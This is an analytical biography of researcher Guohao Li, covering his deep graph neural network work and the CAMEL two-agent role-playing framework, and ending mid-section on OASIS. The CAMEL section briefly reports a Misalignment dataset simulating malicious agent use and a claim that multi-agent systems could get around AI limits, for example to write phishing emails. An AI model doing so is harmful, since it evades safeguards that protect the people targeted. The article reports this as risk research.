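# Guohao Li: from graph learning at KAUST to CAMEL-AI and Eigent AI

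## Doctoral research at KAUST: making graph neural networks deeper

Guohao Li is an artificial intelligence researcher, open-source developer and company founder. He earned his doctorate at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, where he worked on neural networks for data made up of items and the links between them. In 2023 he led CAMEL, one of the first systems in which two language models work through a task by exchanging messages. He then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Oxford, built the open-source community CAMEL-AI.org and founded the company Eigent AI.

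A graph is a set of items (nodes) and the links between pairs of them (edges). Proteins and their interactions form a graph, and so do papers and the citations between them. A graph neural network (GNN) learns from such data. Each node has a list of numbers that describes it, called its features, and the network revises these features in layers. Each layer is one round of computation with its own adjustable weights. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common kind of GNN, each layer combines every node's features with those of its neighbours. After one layer, a node's features reflect its direct neighbours, after two layers they also reflect the neighbours of those neighbours, and so on. A deep network has many layers. Li's later work concerns large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt, and agents, which are language models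 set up to pursue a task over several steps, often with tools.

### Education and research posts

According to KAUST, Li earned a bachelor's degree in communication engineering from Harbin Institute of Technology in 2015, a master's in communication and information systems from the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2018, and a doctorate in computer science from KAUST in 2023. He had defended his doctoral dissertation, *Towards Structured Intelligence with Deep Graph Neural Networks*, on 5 October 2022.

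His supervisor was Bernard Ghanem, a computer vision researcher whose group at KAUST is the Image and Video Understanding Lab. Ghanem co-wrote the graph papers that established Li's reputation, and later the CAMEL paper. The computer science bibliography dblp lists these papers under *Guohao Li 0001*, its entry for the KAUST researcher, and has twelve other entries for people called Guohao Li. The earliest paper in the KAUST entry, from 2018, is about teaching drones to race by imitation, not about graphs.

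Li also worked outside KAUST during his doctorate. He was a research intern at Intel's Intelligent Systems Lab with Vladlen Koltun and Matthias Müller, who had been joint first author of Li's first graph paper at KAUST before moving to Intel. The three of them and Ghanem wrote *Training Graph Neural Networks with 1000 Layers* (2021), which lists both Intel Labs and KAUST as Li's affiliations. Li also visited Fisher Yu's lab at ETH Zurich, and he and Yu co-wrote a 2023 paper on getting a robot to find a named object without task-specific training. He interned at the company Kumo AI with Jure Leskovec, a co-author of GraphSAGE, one of the standard GNNs that Li's papers use for comparison.

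The biography that accompanied the defence also describes Li as a core contributor to PyTorch Geometric (PyG), a library for writing and training GNNs on top of the machine learning framework PyTorch. PyG collects methods from many published papers. Li used it for his experiments from 2020 on.

### Why graph networks had stayed shallow

By 2019, image networks had improved greatly by becoming deeper. ResNet, the best-known design, reached 152 layers. Most leading GNNs had only three or four, and attempts to add more had gone badly. Accuracy fell beyond three layers in one experiment and beyond six in another, and a third network performed best with ten.

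In the dissertation, Li names three obstacles. One is the vanishing gradient. A network learns by passing an error signal backwards from its output, and each layer multiplies that signal by some factor. If the factors are small, little of the signal reaches the early layers, so they hardly learn. A second obstacle is over-fitting. A network with more adjustable weights can memorise its training data instead of finding a pattern that carries over to new data.

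Over-smoothing is specific to graphs. If three nodes in a row have the values 0, 0 and 9, and each node replaces its value with the average of itself and its neighbours, the values become 0, 3 and 4.5, then 1.5, 2.5 and 3.75 after another round. The gap between the highest and the lowest halves each time, from 9 to 4.5 to 2.25. After enough rounds the nodes are nearly identical, and later layers can't distinguish them. A real GNN also applies learned transformations between the rounds, so the example exaggerates the effect, but averaging still tends to make the nodes more alike.

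### Three techniques borrowed from image networks

In *DeepGCNs*, Li, Müller and colleagues (2019) took three techniques that had helped image networks and adapted them for graphs. They presented the work at ICCV, a leading computer vision conference.

The residual connection matters most. An ordinary layer replaces a node's features with new ones. A residual layer computes a change and adds it to what was already there:

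$$h_{l+1} = F(h_l) + h_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the set of features after layer $l$, and $F$ is the layer's usual step of combining neighbours' features and transforming the result. Adding $h_l$ lets the error signal travel backwards without going through $F$, so it reaches earlier layers even where $F$ passes on very little of it. The connection adds no weights.

Dense connections give each layer the outputs of all earlier layers side by side, so nothing computed early on gets lost, but each node's feature list grows with every layer. If a node starts with 6 numbers and every layer adds 32, it carries 6 + 28 × 32 = 902 numbers after 28 layers. Li and colleagues found that dense connections worked about as well as residual ones but used far too much memory in a simple implementation, and they did most of their experiments with residual connections.

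The third technique, dilation, widens the area from which a node collects information without increasing the number of neighbours it has to process. It comes from work on images by Yu and Koltun, both of whom Li worked with during the doctorate. Suppose each node needs *k* = 3 neighbours. Without dilation, these are the three nearest nodes. With a dilation rate of *d* = 2, the network ranks the nearest 3 × 2 = 6 nodes and takes every second one, starting with the first. With *d* = 4, it ranks twelve and takes the first, fifth and ninth. In *DeepGCNs*, the rate rises with depth, and during training the network picks the neighbours at random from the wider set a fifth of the time. The network also recomputes the nearest nodes at every layer from their current features, which improves accuracy but takes a lot of computation.

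### The point cloud experiment

The test was to label 3D scans of building interiors. Each scan is a point cloud, a large set of coloured points in space, and the network has to assign every point to one of 13 classes, such as wall, chair or board. The dataset, S3DIS, covers six indoor areas. The score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is an average over the classes. Each class's value is the number of its points labelled correctly, divided by the number of points that either belong to the class or received its label.

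Across all six areas, a 28-layer network with residual connections and dilation scored 60.0, compared with 56.1 for DGCNN, the shallow network it was built on, and 56.3 for the best earlier method. In the abstract, Li and colleagues attribute the 3.7-point gain over the best earlier method to a 56-layer network, but the six-area comparison used the 28-layer one. They report results for the 56-layer network only in the more detailed tests, where they trained on five areas and tested on area 5.

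Those tests are the more informative part of the paper. The table gives the scores by depth for networks that all use dilation.

| Layers | Without residual connections | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 47.92 | 48.95 |
| 14 | 49.23 | 49.90 |
| 28 | 40.47 | 52.49 |
| 56 | 38.79 | 53.64 |

(The 56-layer networks used 8 neighbours per point and the others 16.)

Without residual connections, the score collapses somewhere between 14 and 28 layers, while with them it keeps rising. This is good evidence that the technique works as Li and colleagues intended, but weaker evidence that depth itself helps. They stress that the 28-layer network loses about 12 points when they remove its residual connections and dilation, but the extra layers themselves caused much of that loss. The 28-layer network scores about three points higher than the best network in the left column, which has 14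 layers, and the 56-layer network scores a little over four points higher.

Widening the network helped about as much as deepening it. With 8 neighbours per point, the 28-layer network scored 49.98. Doubling the number of layers raised the score to 53.64, while doubling the number of features per node instead raised it to 53.78. Li and colleagues acknowledged this, and concluded that a GCN can be made either deeper or wider once gradients no longer vanish.

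A longer version followed in October 2019, and a journal published it in 2023. In it, Li, Müller and colleagues (2019) tested networks of up to 112 layers. At that depth a network without residual connections failed to train, while the residual version converged. It scored 51.97 on area 5, below the 56-layer network, though it used only 4 neighbours per point. The conference version had treated over-smoothing as a result of vanishing gradients. The journal version corrects this and treats them as separate problems. It also adds a more efficient way of combining neighbours, and reports a new record on a graph of protein interactions. The absolute scores call for some caution, because the team tested each model on the test set every tenth pass through the training data and reported the best result. This probably raises all the numbers a little, but it matters less for comparisons within the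 table, since every model had the same advantage.

In a 2020 seminar, Ghanem said the group had been the first to show that GCNs could go as deep as image networks. This seems fair as a claim about how many layers one could train, since earlier attempts had stalled at ten or fewer.

### From 112 layers to 1,001

Point clouds are a slightly odd test for a graph method, because the model has to create the links from the distances between points. In *DeeperGCN*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2020) moved to graphs that already have links, mainly a network of 132,534 proteins with almost 40 million links. The task is to predict what each protein does. The measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

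The main new idea concerns how a node combines the messages from its neighbours. Some GNNs take the mean, others the maximum, and which works better depends on the data. Li and colleagues defined a function that slides between the two:

$$\text{combined message} = \sum_u \frac{e^{\beta m_u}}{\sum_i e^{\beta m_i}}\, m_u$$

Each $m_u$ is a message from one neighbour, and $\beta$ sets how much extra weight the large messages get. For two messages with values 1 and 3, setting $\beta = 0$ counts both equally and gives 2, the mean. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives about 2.76, and as $\beta$ grows the result approaches 3, the maximum. Since the function changes smoothly with $\beta$, the network can learn $\beta$ during training like any other parameter. Li and his co-authors also reordered the steps inside the residual layer so that it could lower a feature as well as increase it. In the old order, the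 last step before the addition removed negative numbers, so a layer could only increase a feature.

The 112-layer residual network with the new ordering reached 0.858, against an earlier record of 0.780. Depth explains only part of this gain, since the team's three-layer network, with no residual connections and plain maximum aggregation, already scored 0.834. With the new residual layers, going from 3 to 7 layers raised the score from 0.829 to 0.845, and the next 105 layers added 0.013. The adjustable aggregation reached 0.860 at best on this dataset, little better than the plain maximum, but it clearly beat the mean and saves the user from trying each option.

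By this point memory limited how deep the networks could be. A network normally has to keep every layer's output until the backward pass to compute the error signal, so memory use grows in proportion to depth. The 112-layer network took 27.1 gigabytes, and a deeper one did not fit in the graphics processor's memory.

For the 2021 paper Li and colleagues adapted reversible connections, another idea with a history in image and language models. If one can work out a layer's input from its output, there is no need to store the input. The trick is to split each node's features into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and to update them in turn:

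$$a' = a + f(b), \qquad b' = b + g(a')$$

To recover the inputs, one first computes $b = b' - g(a')$ and then $a = a' - f(b)$. For example, let $a = 1$, $b = 2$, $f(x) = 3x$ and $g(x) = x^2$. Then $a' = 1 + 6 = 7$ and $b' = 2 + 49 = 51$. From 7 and 51 alone, one recovers $b = 51 - 49 = 2$ and $a = 7 - 6 = 1$. The functions $f$ and $g$ need not be reversible themselves, so they can be ordinary graph layers. During training, the network stores only the last layer's output and rebuilds the rest during the backward pass. Dropout, the common practice of switching off random features during training, complicates this because the rebuilt values are wrong unless the same features are switched off again. The team therefore used one random pattern for all layers and saved it.

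Memory use then no longer depends on depth, but the network has to compute some values twice. Li and colleagues reported that this added less than 40 per cent to training time. A network with 1,001 layers used 2.86 gigabytes of memory in training and scored 87.74 per cent on the protein graph. The previous best method scored 86.91 per cent and needed 27.2 gigabytes. The 1,001-layer network took 13.5 days to train on one processor.

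A network with 448 layers and almost three times as many features per node scored higher than the 1,001-layer network, at 88.24 per cent. On a graph of paper citations, a five-layer network scored highest. The team also trained networks in which all layers share the same weights, so that adding layers does not add weights. Additional layers helped these networks less after about the seventh. These results suggest that the gains came mostly from having more weights, as Li and colleagues also noted, and that depth was one way to add them. The memory saving is the more solid contribution, and judging by the numbers, I think it is at least as useful for wide networks as for deep ones.

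### Searching for designs automatically

A second strand of the dissertation uses a program to choose the network's design. *SGAS* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2019) starts from DARTS, a method that searches for a small building block to stack into a full network. At each connection in the block, DARTS runs a weighted mixture of all candidate operations. When the search ends, it keeps the operation with the largest weight and discards the others. This is a problem because the remaining network differs from the mixture used during the search.

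To measure the problem, Li and colleagues ran DARTS ten times on an image dataset and compared how the ten designs ranked during the search with how they ranked after full training. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation, the two versions of DARTS scored 0.16 and −0.29, so rankings during the search were a poor guide to the final rankings. SGAS settles the design one connection at a time. Every few rounds, it picks a connection where the choice looks important and clear, fixes the operation there, deletes the alternatives and continues training. By the end of the search, the network being trained is the actual design. Agreement rose to 0.56 and 0.42 for the two selection rules the team tried.

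The gains in accuracy were small for GCNs. On recognising 3D objects, the designs from the better rule averaged 92.93 per cent, compared with 92.65 for designs picked at random from the same options and 92.9 for the best hand-made network. On protein interactions, the average SGAS design fell slightly short of the best hand-made one, which was Li's own, and the best SGAS design beat it by 0.03 points with fewer than half the weights. The random designs did so well that the list of options seems to have mattered more than the search, and Li and colleagues called random search a strong baseline. The method was clearly fast, taking four minutes for the protein search. A follow-up with Mengmeng Xu and others, *LC-NAS* (2020), used SGAS to look for point cloud networks that run within a set time limit.

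### Whether depth still matters

The records no longer stand, and the early hope that GNNs would improve with depth as image networks did has mostly not held up. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) calls that expectation wrong. On the usual test datasets, it attributes most of the measured performance to averaging over neighbours and little to the deep architecture around it. *Position* (2026), a paper against the field's preoccupation with over-smoothing, tests depth more directly, using a GCN and three methods of preventing over-smoothing at a range of depths. Very deep versions brought no significant improvement, even when the methods did prevent over-smoothing.

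There is still some disagreement about the main obstacle to depth. *The Oversmoothing Fallacy* (2025) argues that it was always vanishing gradients rather than over-smoothing. This fits Li's 2019 results rather well, since residual connections mainly help with vanishing gradients. The question remains open partly because, according to the same paper, researchers who tune GNNs mostly try fewer than ten layers, which leaves the benefits of depth largely unexplored. Kelesis and Fotakis did find, in *Analyzing the Effect of Embedding Norms and Singular Values to Oversmoothing* (2025), that deep networks with less over-smoothing beat shallow ones on some tasks.

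Part of the difficulty is that "depth" means both how far information travels across the graph and how many learned transformations it goes through. Each new layer in Li's networks added to both. Kelesis and Fotakis separate them by spreading many propagation steps over a few trainable layers. This looks more efficient than hundreds of full layers for tasks that depend on distant nodes. Many tasks depend on nearby nodes instead, and a shallow network is probably enough for those.

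## The 2023 CAMEL experiments: two language models working by conversation

In March 2023, five months after defending his dissertation on graphs, Li posted *CAMEL*, a paper about chatbots written with Hammoud and three others at KAUST. Chatbots built on large language models could already complete fairly complicated tasks, but usually only if a person kept telling them what to do next. Li and his colleagues asked whether another agent could give those instructions instead. Their example is someone who wants a trading program but knows nothing about trading. This person will struggle to write good prompts, because deciding what to ask for next requires some knowledge of trading.

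Li, Hasan Hammoud and Hani Itani contributed equally to the paper, and the other two authors were Dmitrii Khizbullin and Ghanem. An early project page from CAMEL-AI, the open-source community that grew out of the work, dates the first release of the software to 21 March 2023 and the first two datasets to 2 April. The team presented the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, at the end of that year.

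The paper opens with a quotation from Marvin Minsky, who explained intelligence in *The Society of Mind* (1986) as the product of many simple processes. In his 2023 NeurIPS talk *Building AI Society with Agents*, Li summarised Minsky's view as saying that mindless agents become intelligent by joining in societies. The analogy with CAMEL is loose, because Minsky's agents are simple and differ from one another, while CAMEL's two agents were both gpt-3.5-turbo, a capable general-purpose model from OpenAI, and differed only in their opening instructions.

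### A role-playing session

In the method, called role-playing, one agent acts as a user who gives instructions and another acts as an assistant who carries them out. A human supplies a rough idea and names the two roles. In the paper's main example, the idea is to develop a trading bot for the stock market, with a stock trader as the AI user and a Python programmer as the AI assistant.

Before they start, a third agent, the task specifier, turns the idea into a specific task. Here the task was to build a bot that monitors social media for positive and negative comments about a stock and trades on the results. Li and colleagues added this step because the agents need a concrete task, which a non-expert may find hard to write. The step also takes decisions away from the human, whose idea did not mention social media.

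The trader first tells the programmer to install the Python libraries needed for the job. The programmer replies with three libraries and the commands to install them, then asks for the next request. The trader tells the programmer to import the libraries, the programmer writes the code, and so on. When the AI user judges the task complete, it sends a fixed end-of-task marker and the conversation stops.

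A real stock trader would be unlikely to tell a programmer to import libraries. The AI user can do so because the same model plays both roles and has the same knowledge of Python in each. So the roles probably divide the labour more than the knowledge, with one agent planning and the other executing.

The loop is easy to write down. Let $M_t$ be the history of all instructions and solutions up to step $t$, $U$ the AI user and $A$ the AI assistant. Then

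$$I_{t+1} = U(M_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = A(M_t, I_{t+1}), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{(I_{t+1}, S_{t+1})\}$$

In the trading example, $M_0$ contains the exchange about installing libraries. The user reads it and produces $I_1$, the instruction to import them. The assistant reads both and produces $S_1$, the code. The new pair joins the history, which the user reads before giving its next instruction.

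Long conversations get expensive because the agents reread the whole history before writing each message. The twentieth message requires reading the 19 earlier ones, so a conversation of 20 messages requires 0 + 1 + … + 19 = 190 readings. A conversation of 40 messages requires 780, which is about four times as much reading if all messages have the same length. The team set a limit of 40 messages to control the cost.

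Li and colleagues remark that message-passing graphs could extend the scheme to any number of agents. This connects to Li's earlier work on graph networks. The agents would be the nodes, and neighbours would exchange messages in text. They give the idea only one sentence, though, and the role-playing experiments used two agents.

The team also describes an optional critic, either another agent or a human, who chooses between several proposed messages or comments on them. Repeated choices amount to a search through a tree of possible conversations.

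### Prompts written against four failures

People write prompts only at the start of a session. After that, the two agents prompt each other. Li and colleagues call this inception prompting, apparently after the film *Inception*, which they quote. The inception prompt has one part for the task specifier, one for the assistant and one for the user. The last two are nearly symmetrical. Each specifies the agent's role, its partner's role, the task and the format of the agent's messages.

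Much of the wording responds to four ways in which conversations went wrong.

| Failure | What happened | Relevant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Role flipping | The assistant started giving instructions, and sometimes the user followed them | Never flip roles, and the assistant must never instruct the user |
| Repeated instructions | The assistant restated the instruction instead of carrying it out | Write a specific solution that completes the instruction |
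| Empty promises | The assistant replied "I will…" and did nothing more | Start with the word "Solution" and give implementations and examples |
| Endless loops | The agents kept thanking each other or saying goodbye | The user sends only the end-of-task marker once the task is complete |

Li and colleagues explain three of these rules themselves. They don't link repeated instructions to a particular rule, so the table lists the closest match.

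The prompts did not eliminate the failures, since the team reports finding all four when it analysed the finished datasets. In some of the endless loops, the agents apparently recognised that they were stuck but still could not stop. The software therefore ends a conversation if the user gives no instruction for three rounds, if the assistant gives an instruction, if either agent reaches its token limit, or if the conversation reaches 40 messages.

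Of these endings, only the end-of-task marker suggests success, and it reflects only the AI user's judgment. The basic loop doesn't run the code or check the answer. The body of the paper also doesn't report how often each failure occurred or how many conversations ended with the marker, so it is hard to judge how well the prompts worked.

The AI user must give one instruction at a time, with any extra input on a separate line. This layout was chosen because it is the usual one for data that trains models to follow instructions, so each session also produces a set of training examples. The datasets became one of the more widely used parts of the project.

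### Generating 25,000 conversations

To produce conversations in bulk, the team also removed the human from the first step. It asked the model to list 50 roles for the assistant and 50 for the user, then invent 10 tasks for each pair. The resulting 50 × 50 × 10 = 25,000 conversations make up the AI Society dataset. For a second dataset, Code, Li lists 20 programming languages, 50 domains and 50 tasks, or 50,000 combinations. The Math and Science datasets instead consist of single questions with single answers, on topics that a model also generated.

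"Society" is a rather strong word for these experiments, because one model, gpt-3.5-turbo, invented the roles and tasks, made the tasks specific and wrote both sides of every conversation. The conversations are a good record of how that model behaves when it talks to itself, including its failures, which is partly why the team wanted them. They are much weaker evidence of how people in those 50 occupations would work together.

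### Comparing a conversation with a single answer

For the main evaluation, the team randomly selected 100 tasks from AI Society and 100 from Code. It compared CAMEL's solution to each task with a single-shot solution, which was gpt-3.5-turbo's reply to one prompt. A 40-message conversation is awkward to compare with a single reply, so GPT-4, a stronger model, first condensed each conversation into one final solution.

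Human participants then saw the two solutions side by side, without knowing which was which, and voted for one or declared a draw. They cast 453 votes, all on AI Society tasks, because people find it hard to assess code without running it. GPT-4 also judged solutions to both the AI Society and coding tasks.

| Tasks | Judge | CAMEL preferred | Single-shot preferred | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Society | Humans | 76.3% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
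| AI Society | GPT-4 | 73.0% | 23.0% | 4.0% |
| Code | GPT-4 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |

The human result corresponds to about 346 votes for CAMEL, 47 for the single reply and 60 draws. Many votes concern the same pair of texts because there were only 100 tasks, so the sample is effectively smaller than the vote count suggests, but a lead this large is very unlikely to be chance. Li and colleagues describe the human and GPT-4 results as highly aligned, which is true of the share that CAMEL won, but GPT-4 chose the single reply more than twice as often as the humans did and rarely declared a draw.

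In a table caption, the paper attributes the lead to the "multi-agent cooperative approach", but the cause is harder to establish because the two sides differed in more than the number of agents. CAMEL could make up to 40 model calls on a task, while the single-shot solution used one. A model that gets 20 turns to add detail will probably write a fuller answer, whether a second agent or a script prompts it to continue.

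The summary is a bigger problem because it meant the judges compared text written by GPT-4 with text written by a weaker model. Li and colleagues had sensible reasons for using it, since GPT-4 could read longer texts and the summary hid the conversational format that would have identified CAMEL. But GPT-4 could have removed repetition, repaired mistakes or filled gaps while condensing a conversation, and it didn't edit the single reply. In the automated evaluation, GPT-4 was also judging its own writing. The human votes make it unlikely that a preference for its own writing explains the whole result, but the humans read the same summaries.

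Two further conditions would have helped to separate these effects. In one, GPT-4 would rewrite the single-shot replies. In the other, a single agent would plan and answer with the same number of calls, and GPT-4 would summarise its work in the same way. If CAMEL still won clearly in this second comparison, the advantage would come from the second agent. As it stands, the experiment shows that the whole procedure, including the GPT-4 summary, gives answers people like better than one reply from gpt-3.5-turbo.

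This is still useful to someone who can't or won't write follow-up prompts, but it only partly answers the team's original question of whether an agent can replace the human who keeps prompting a chatbot. The experiments compared CAMEL with a chatbot that was prompted only once, whereas a better test would compare it with a chatbot that a person kept prompting.

### Training a small model on the data

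The team also tested whether the datasets could improve another model. It took LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion adjustable weights, and fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. It started with the AI Society dataset, then added Code, Math and Science one at a time. After each addition, GPT-4 compared the new version's answers with those of the previous version.

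Li and colleagues report that every added dataset improved the model in its own domain, and call this an emergence of knowledge. Their counts support the claim for mathematics, where the new version won 16 of 20 comparisons and lost 3, and for science, where it won 49 of 60 and lost 2. The counts hardly support it for programming, where the new version won 10 comparisons, lost 9 and drew 1 after the team added the Code dataset.

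Most of the improvement in coding had come a step earlier, when the version trained on AI Society alone beat the original LLaMA-7B on all 20 coding tasks. Li and his co-authors point out that AI Society's roles include programmers. Another likely reason is that the original LLaMA-7B had learned to continue text, not to follow instructions, so almost any set of instructions and answers would have made its replies more useful. Such gains are better evidence that the model learned the format of answering instructions than that it learned more about programming.

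HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, gives firmer evidence because it scores a model's code by running tests on it, not by a judge's preference. Pass@1 is the percentage of problems a model solves with one attempt, and pass@100 is the percentage it solves at least once in 100 attempts. Vicuna-7B, in the table below, is another fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@100 |
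|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 10.5% | 36.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 11.0% | 42.9% |
| CAMEL-7B (all four datasets) | 14.0% | 57.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 69.4% | 94.0% |

With one attempt per problem, the fine-tuned model scored only 3.5 points higher than the original model. With 100 attempts, it scored over 21 points higher, so it could produce a correct program for many more problems but seldom did so on the first attempt. It remained far behind gpt-3.5-turbo. The result shows that the data was useful for training, but not that conversations between two agents make better training data than ordinary questions and answers, because CAMEL-7B learned from both.

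### What the paper says about alignment

Li and colleagues define AI alignment as the effort to make AI systems keep to the goals, interests and values their designers intended. Most of the paper addresses a more modest problem, getting two agents to stick to their roles and finish the task. The prompts also include a broader rule that the assistant should decline instructions it can't carry out for physical, moral or legal reasons or because it lacks the ability, and that the user agent should expect such refusals. The team writes that this rule prohibits harmful, false and illegal output, which seems too strong, since a prompt can't guarantee that a model will refuse.

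The team also produced a Misalignment dataset, which simulates malicious uses of an autonomous agent system. Its stated purpose is to show the risks of such a system when it is not aligned. CAMEL-AI's home page, *We are Building A HuggingFace-like Community for Multi-agent systems*, quotes *The Economist* as reporting that Li pointed out that multi-agent systems could get around the usual limits on AI, with phishing emails as one example.

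The problem behind the dataset is real, because role-playing deliberately removes the person who, in an ordinary chat, writes the prompts and can stop when something goes wrong. The AI user is a poor replacement for that safeguard because it is the same model as the assistant and likely to share its blind spots. A human critic would restore some oversight but would also bring back some of the labour the method was meant to save. The body of the paper raises these risks without measuring them, so it is better read as an early warning than as a study of how often agents misbehave.

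### Later use of the method and data

Other researchers could easily reuse the prompts because they are just text. By May 2023, *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* had used role-playing and the inception prompts to study how gpt-3.5-turbo agents cooperate and where they fail.

The best-documented use of CAMEL's data is in MosaicML's *MPT-30B-Chat* (2023), a chatbot with 30 billion weights, released that June. Its documentation lists 301 million tokens (the fragments of words in which models process text) from CAMEL, or 19.54 per cent of the fine-tuning data. Only ShareGPT supplied more, at 53.24 per cent. Databricks' *MPT-30B* (2023) reports that the chatbot scored 37.2 per cent on HumanEval, but this score doesn't show how much CAMEL's data contributed, because the chatbot also used seven other sources and a much larger base model. CAMEL's code was free for any use,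 but its data and MPT-30B-Chat were licensed for non-commercial use only.

Not all of this later training used two-agent conversations. The documentation for *OpenHermes 7B*, another open chatbot, lists CAMEL-AI's "domain expert datasets" among its sources. These are probably the Math and Science sets, which consist of single questions and answers. A testimonial on CAMEL-AI's home page describes the domain expert data as 25,000 conversations between two agents, which sounds like AI Society, and names Microsoft's Phi as a model trained on it. This is weaker evidence than a developer's own list of training data, because it comes from a third party and seems to confuse two datasets.

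## Oxford and the CAMEL-AI.org community

After the doctorate, Li became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Oxford with Philip Torr, who was elected a Fellow of the Royal Society in 2021 for his work on computer vision. The Torr Vision Group lists Li as a former postdoc who is still a collaborating research scientist. It gives no dates for the post, but Li listed Oxford as an affiliation on several papers from 2024.

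Li's supervisors, Ghanem at KAUST and Torr at Oxford, both stayed involved in his work on agents. They co-wrote the papers on the three research projects described below, and CAMEL-AI lists them as advisers and Li as its founder and chief executive.

### From a code release to a community

Li's team created the public repository for CAMEL's code on 17 March 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The code's Apache 2.0 licence let outsiders change and redistribute it without asking Li. By the end of 2023, Li was presenting CAMEL-AI.org as an open-source research organisation and inviting the NeurIPS audience to join.

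In CAMEL-AI's *Exploring AI and Trust*, Chengxing Xie recalls joining the project as an intern in the second year of his undergraduate degree in China. After a senior mentor recommended it, Xie contacted Li, and they discussed their backgrounds and research interests. Xie was also a visiting student at KAUST during the internship, and Li organised regular research discussions. The work led to a NeurIPS paper with Xie as joint first author.

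The community has depended on universities as well as volunteers. The simulation project OASIS had 23 authors. More than half had posts at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and two were independent researchers.

Stars on GitHub, which hosts the community's code, are the usual evidence of its growth. CAMEL had 4,496 stars in May 2024 and about 16,700 by April 2026, when Li's GitHub profile also showed 19,700 for OWL, a later task-automation project. A star is a bookmark that any user can add with one click. Stars measure attention fairly well, but not how many people run the software, how well it works or how many contribute to it. People seldom remove them, so the total can keep rising after a project falls out of use. Stars are also a poor guide to research value. CRAB, which CAMEL-AI presents as its main early work on environments, had only 413.

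### The dispute with AutoGen

CAMEL soon had a larger competitor in AutoGen, a framework from Microsoft and two American universities for building applications from agents that converse. AG2's *What's New in AutoGen?* (2024) reported that AutoGen had over 22,000 GitHub stars in March 2024, about five times as many as CAMEL had that May.

According to the episode notes for *Finding the scaling laws of agent*, the talktank's podcast interview with Li, AutoGen's team quoted CAMEL's early work but did not give it enough credit. The notes, which are the producers' summary rather than Li's own words, also put CAMEL almost half a year ahead of Microsoft.

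The half-year gap is roughly right for the papers, which appeared in March and August 2023, but the code dates are much closer. In a project history copied by Ecosyste.ms, AutoGen's developers date its creation to 29 March, eight days after CAMEL's first release. AutoGen began inside FLAML, an existing open-source project, and got its own repository in October. The developers don't say in the history what the March code did. In AutoGen's documentation, they also ask users to cite an earlier paper on finding cost-effective settings for language models, so the first version may have been for finding those settings rather than for conversations between agents.

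*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) cited CAMEL and described its role-playing and inception prompting in the section on related work. Of the four other multi-agent systems in a table, the paper classed only CAMEL as general infrastructure for building applications. It also said that CAMEL did not support tools such as code execution. This was arguable, since Li's NeurIPS slides include a tool-using agent from the CAMEL paper, and a revised version of the *AutoGen* paper says only that CAMEL lacks "native" support. The revision puts the comparison in an appendix and adds that CAMEL usually fails to solve problems because it can't run code.

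AutoGen's basic pair, a "user proxy" and an "assistant", resembles CAMEL's AI user and AI assistant. But CAMEL's user is a language model that generates the next instruction, while AutoGen's proxy passes on a human's replies or runs the assistant's code. Wu and colleagues present CAMEL as a comparison rather than a source of their design. CAMEL's team published first and could reasonably have wanted more recognition, but the resemblance doesn't show that AutoGen's team copied anything.

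CAMEL-AI's claim to be first also depends on the wording. In its mission statement, it calls CAMEL the first multi-agent framework based on ChatGPT, "to our knowledge". On GitHub, the claim is "the first and the best multi-agent framework", which is wrong because researchers had built multi-agent systems for decades before language models could hold a conversation. The claim about ChatGPT is plausible, though CAMEL came out only weeks before other projects from spring 2023.

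### Do language models trust like people?

*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which came out of Xie's internship, tests whether agents can stand in for people in social science experiments. The paper lists Li at Oxford, but according to a footnote he did the work while at KAUST. The experiments use the trust game, a standard experiment in behavioural economics. One player receives $10 and may send some of it to a second player. The experimenter triples whatever is sent, and the second player may return part of it. If the first player sends $6, the second receives $18, and if the second then returns $9, the first ends up with $13, more than at the start. But the second player could also keep everything.

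The team had GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background, and asked various models to take on each persona and play as the first player. Most models sent a positive amount within the $10 limit.

Sending money could reflect generosity instead of trust, so the team also used the dictator game, which is the same except that the second player can't return anything. The difference in the amounts sent in the two games shows how much the hope of getting money back matters.

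| First player | Average sent, trust game | Average sent, dictator game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | $6.0 | $3.6 | $2.4 |
| GPT-4 | $6.9 | $6.3 | $0.6 |

Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 is highly aligned with human trust behaviour. The chance of a return changed how much GPT-4 gave in the same direction as it did for people, which was not true of Llama2-13b, a smaller model. But the effect was only a quarter as large as in people, so using GPT-4 to predict the size of the human response would have given a badly wrong answer. GPT-4 also seemed more generous than people on this test, giving away most of its money even when it could get nothing back.

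The models also wrote out their beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing an amount. The team took the match between these reasons and the amounts as evidence that the choices were not random. That seems fair, but a model can write a plausible reason that did not produce its choice.

In other tests, the agents' trust varied with the other player's demographics. The agents trusted humans more than other agents, and instructions could lower their trust more easily than raise it. ICML, another leading machine learning conference, had rejected an earlier version of the paper. Xie thought this was mainly because its claims were too bold for the evidence, and the team revised them before submitting to NeurIPS.

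### A million simulated users

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to whole social networks. It can simulate X and Reddit with up to a million agents, whose core features come from CAMEL. Li was one of the paper's three corresponding authors.

A database stores the users, posts, comments and who follows whom. A recommendation system then picks the posts each agent sees. For Reddit, it uses a version of the site's published ranking formula:

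$$h = \log_{10}\big(\max(|u-d|,\,1)\big) + \operatorname{sign}(u-d)\,\frac{t-t_0}{45000}$$

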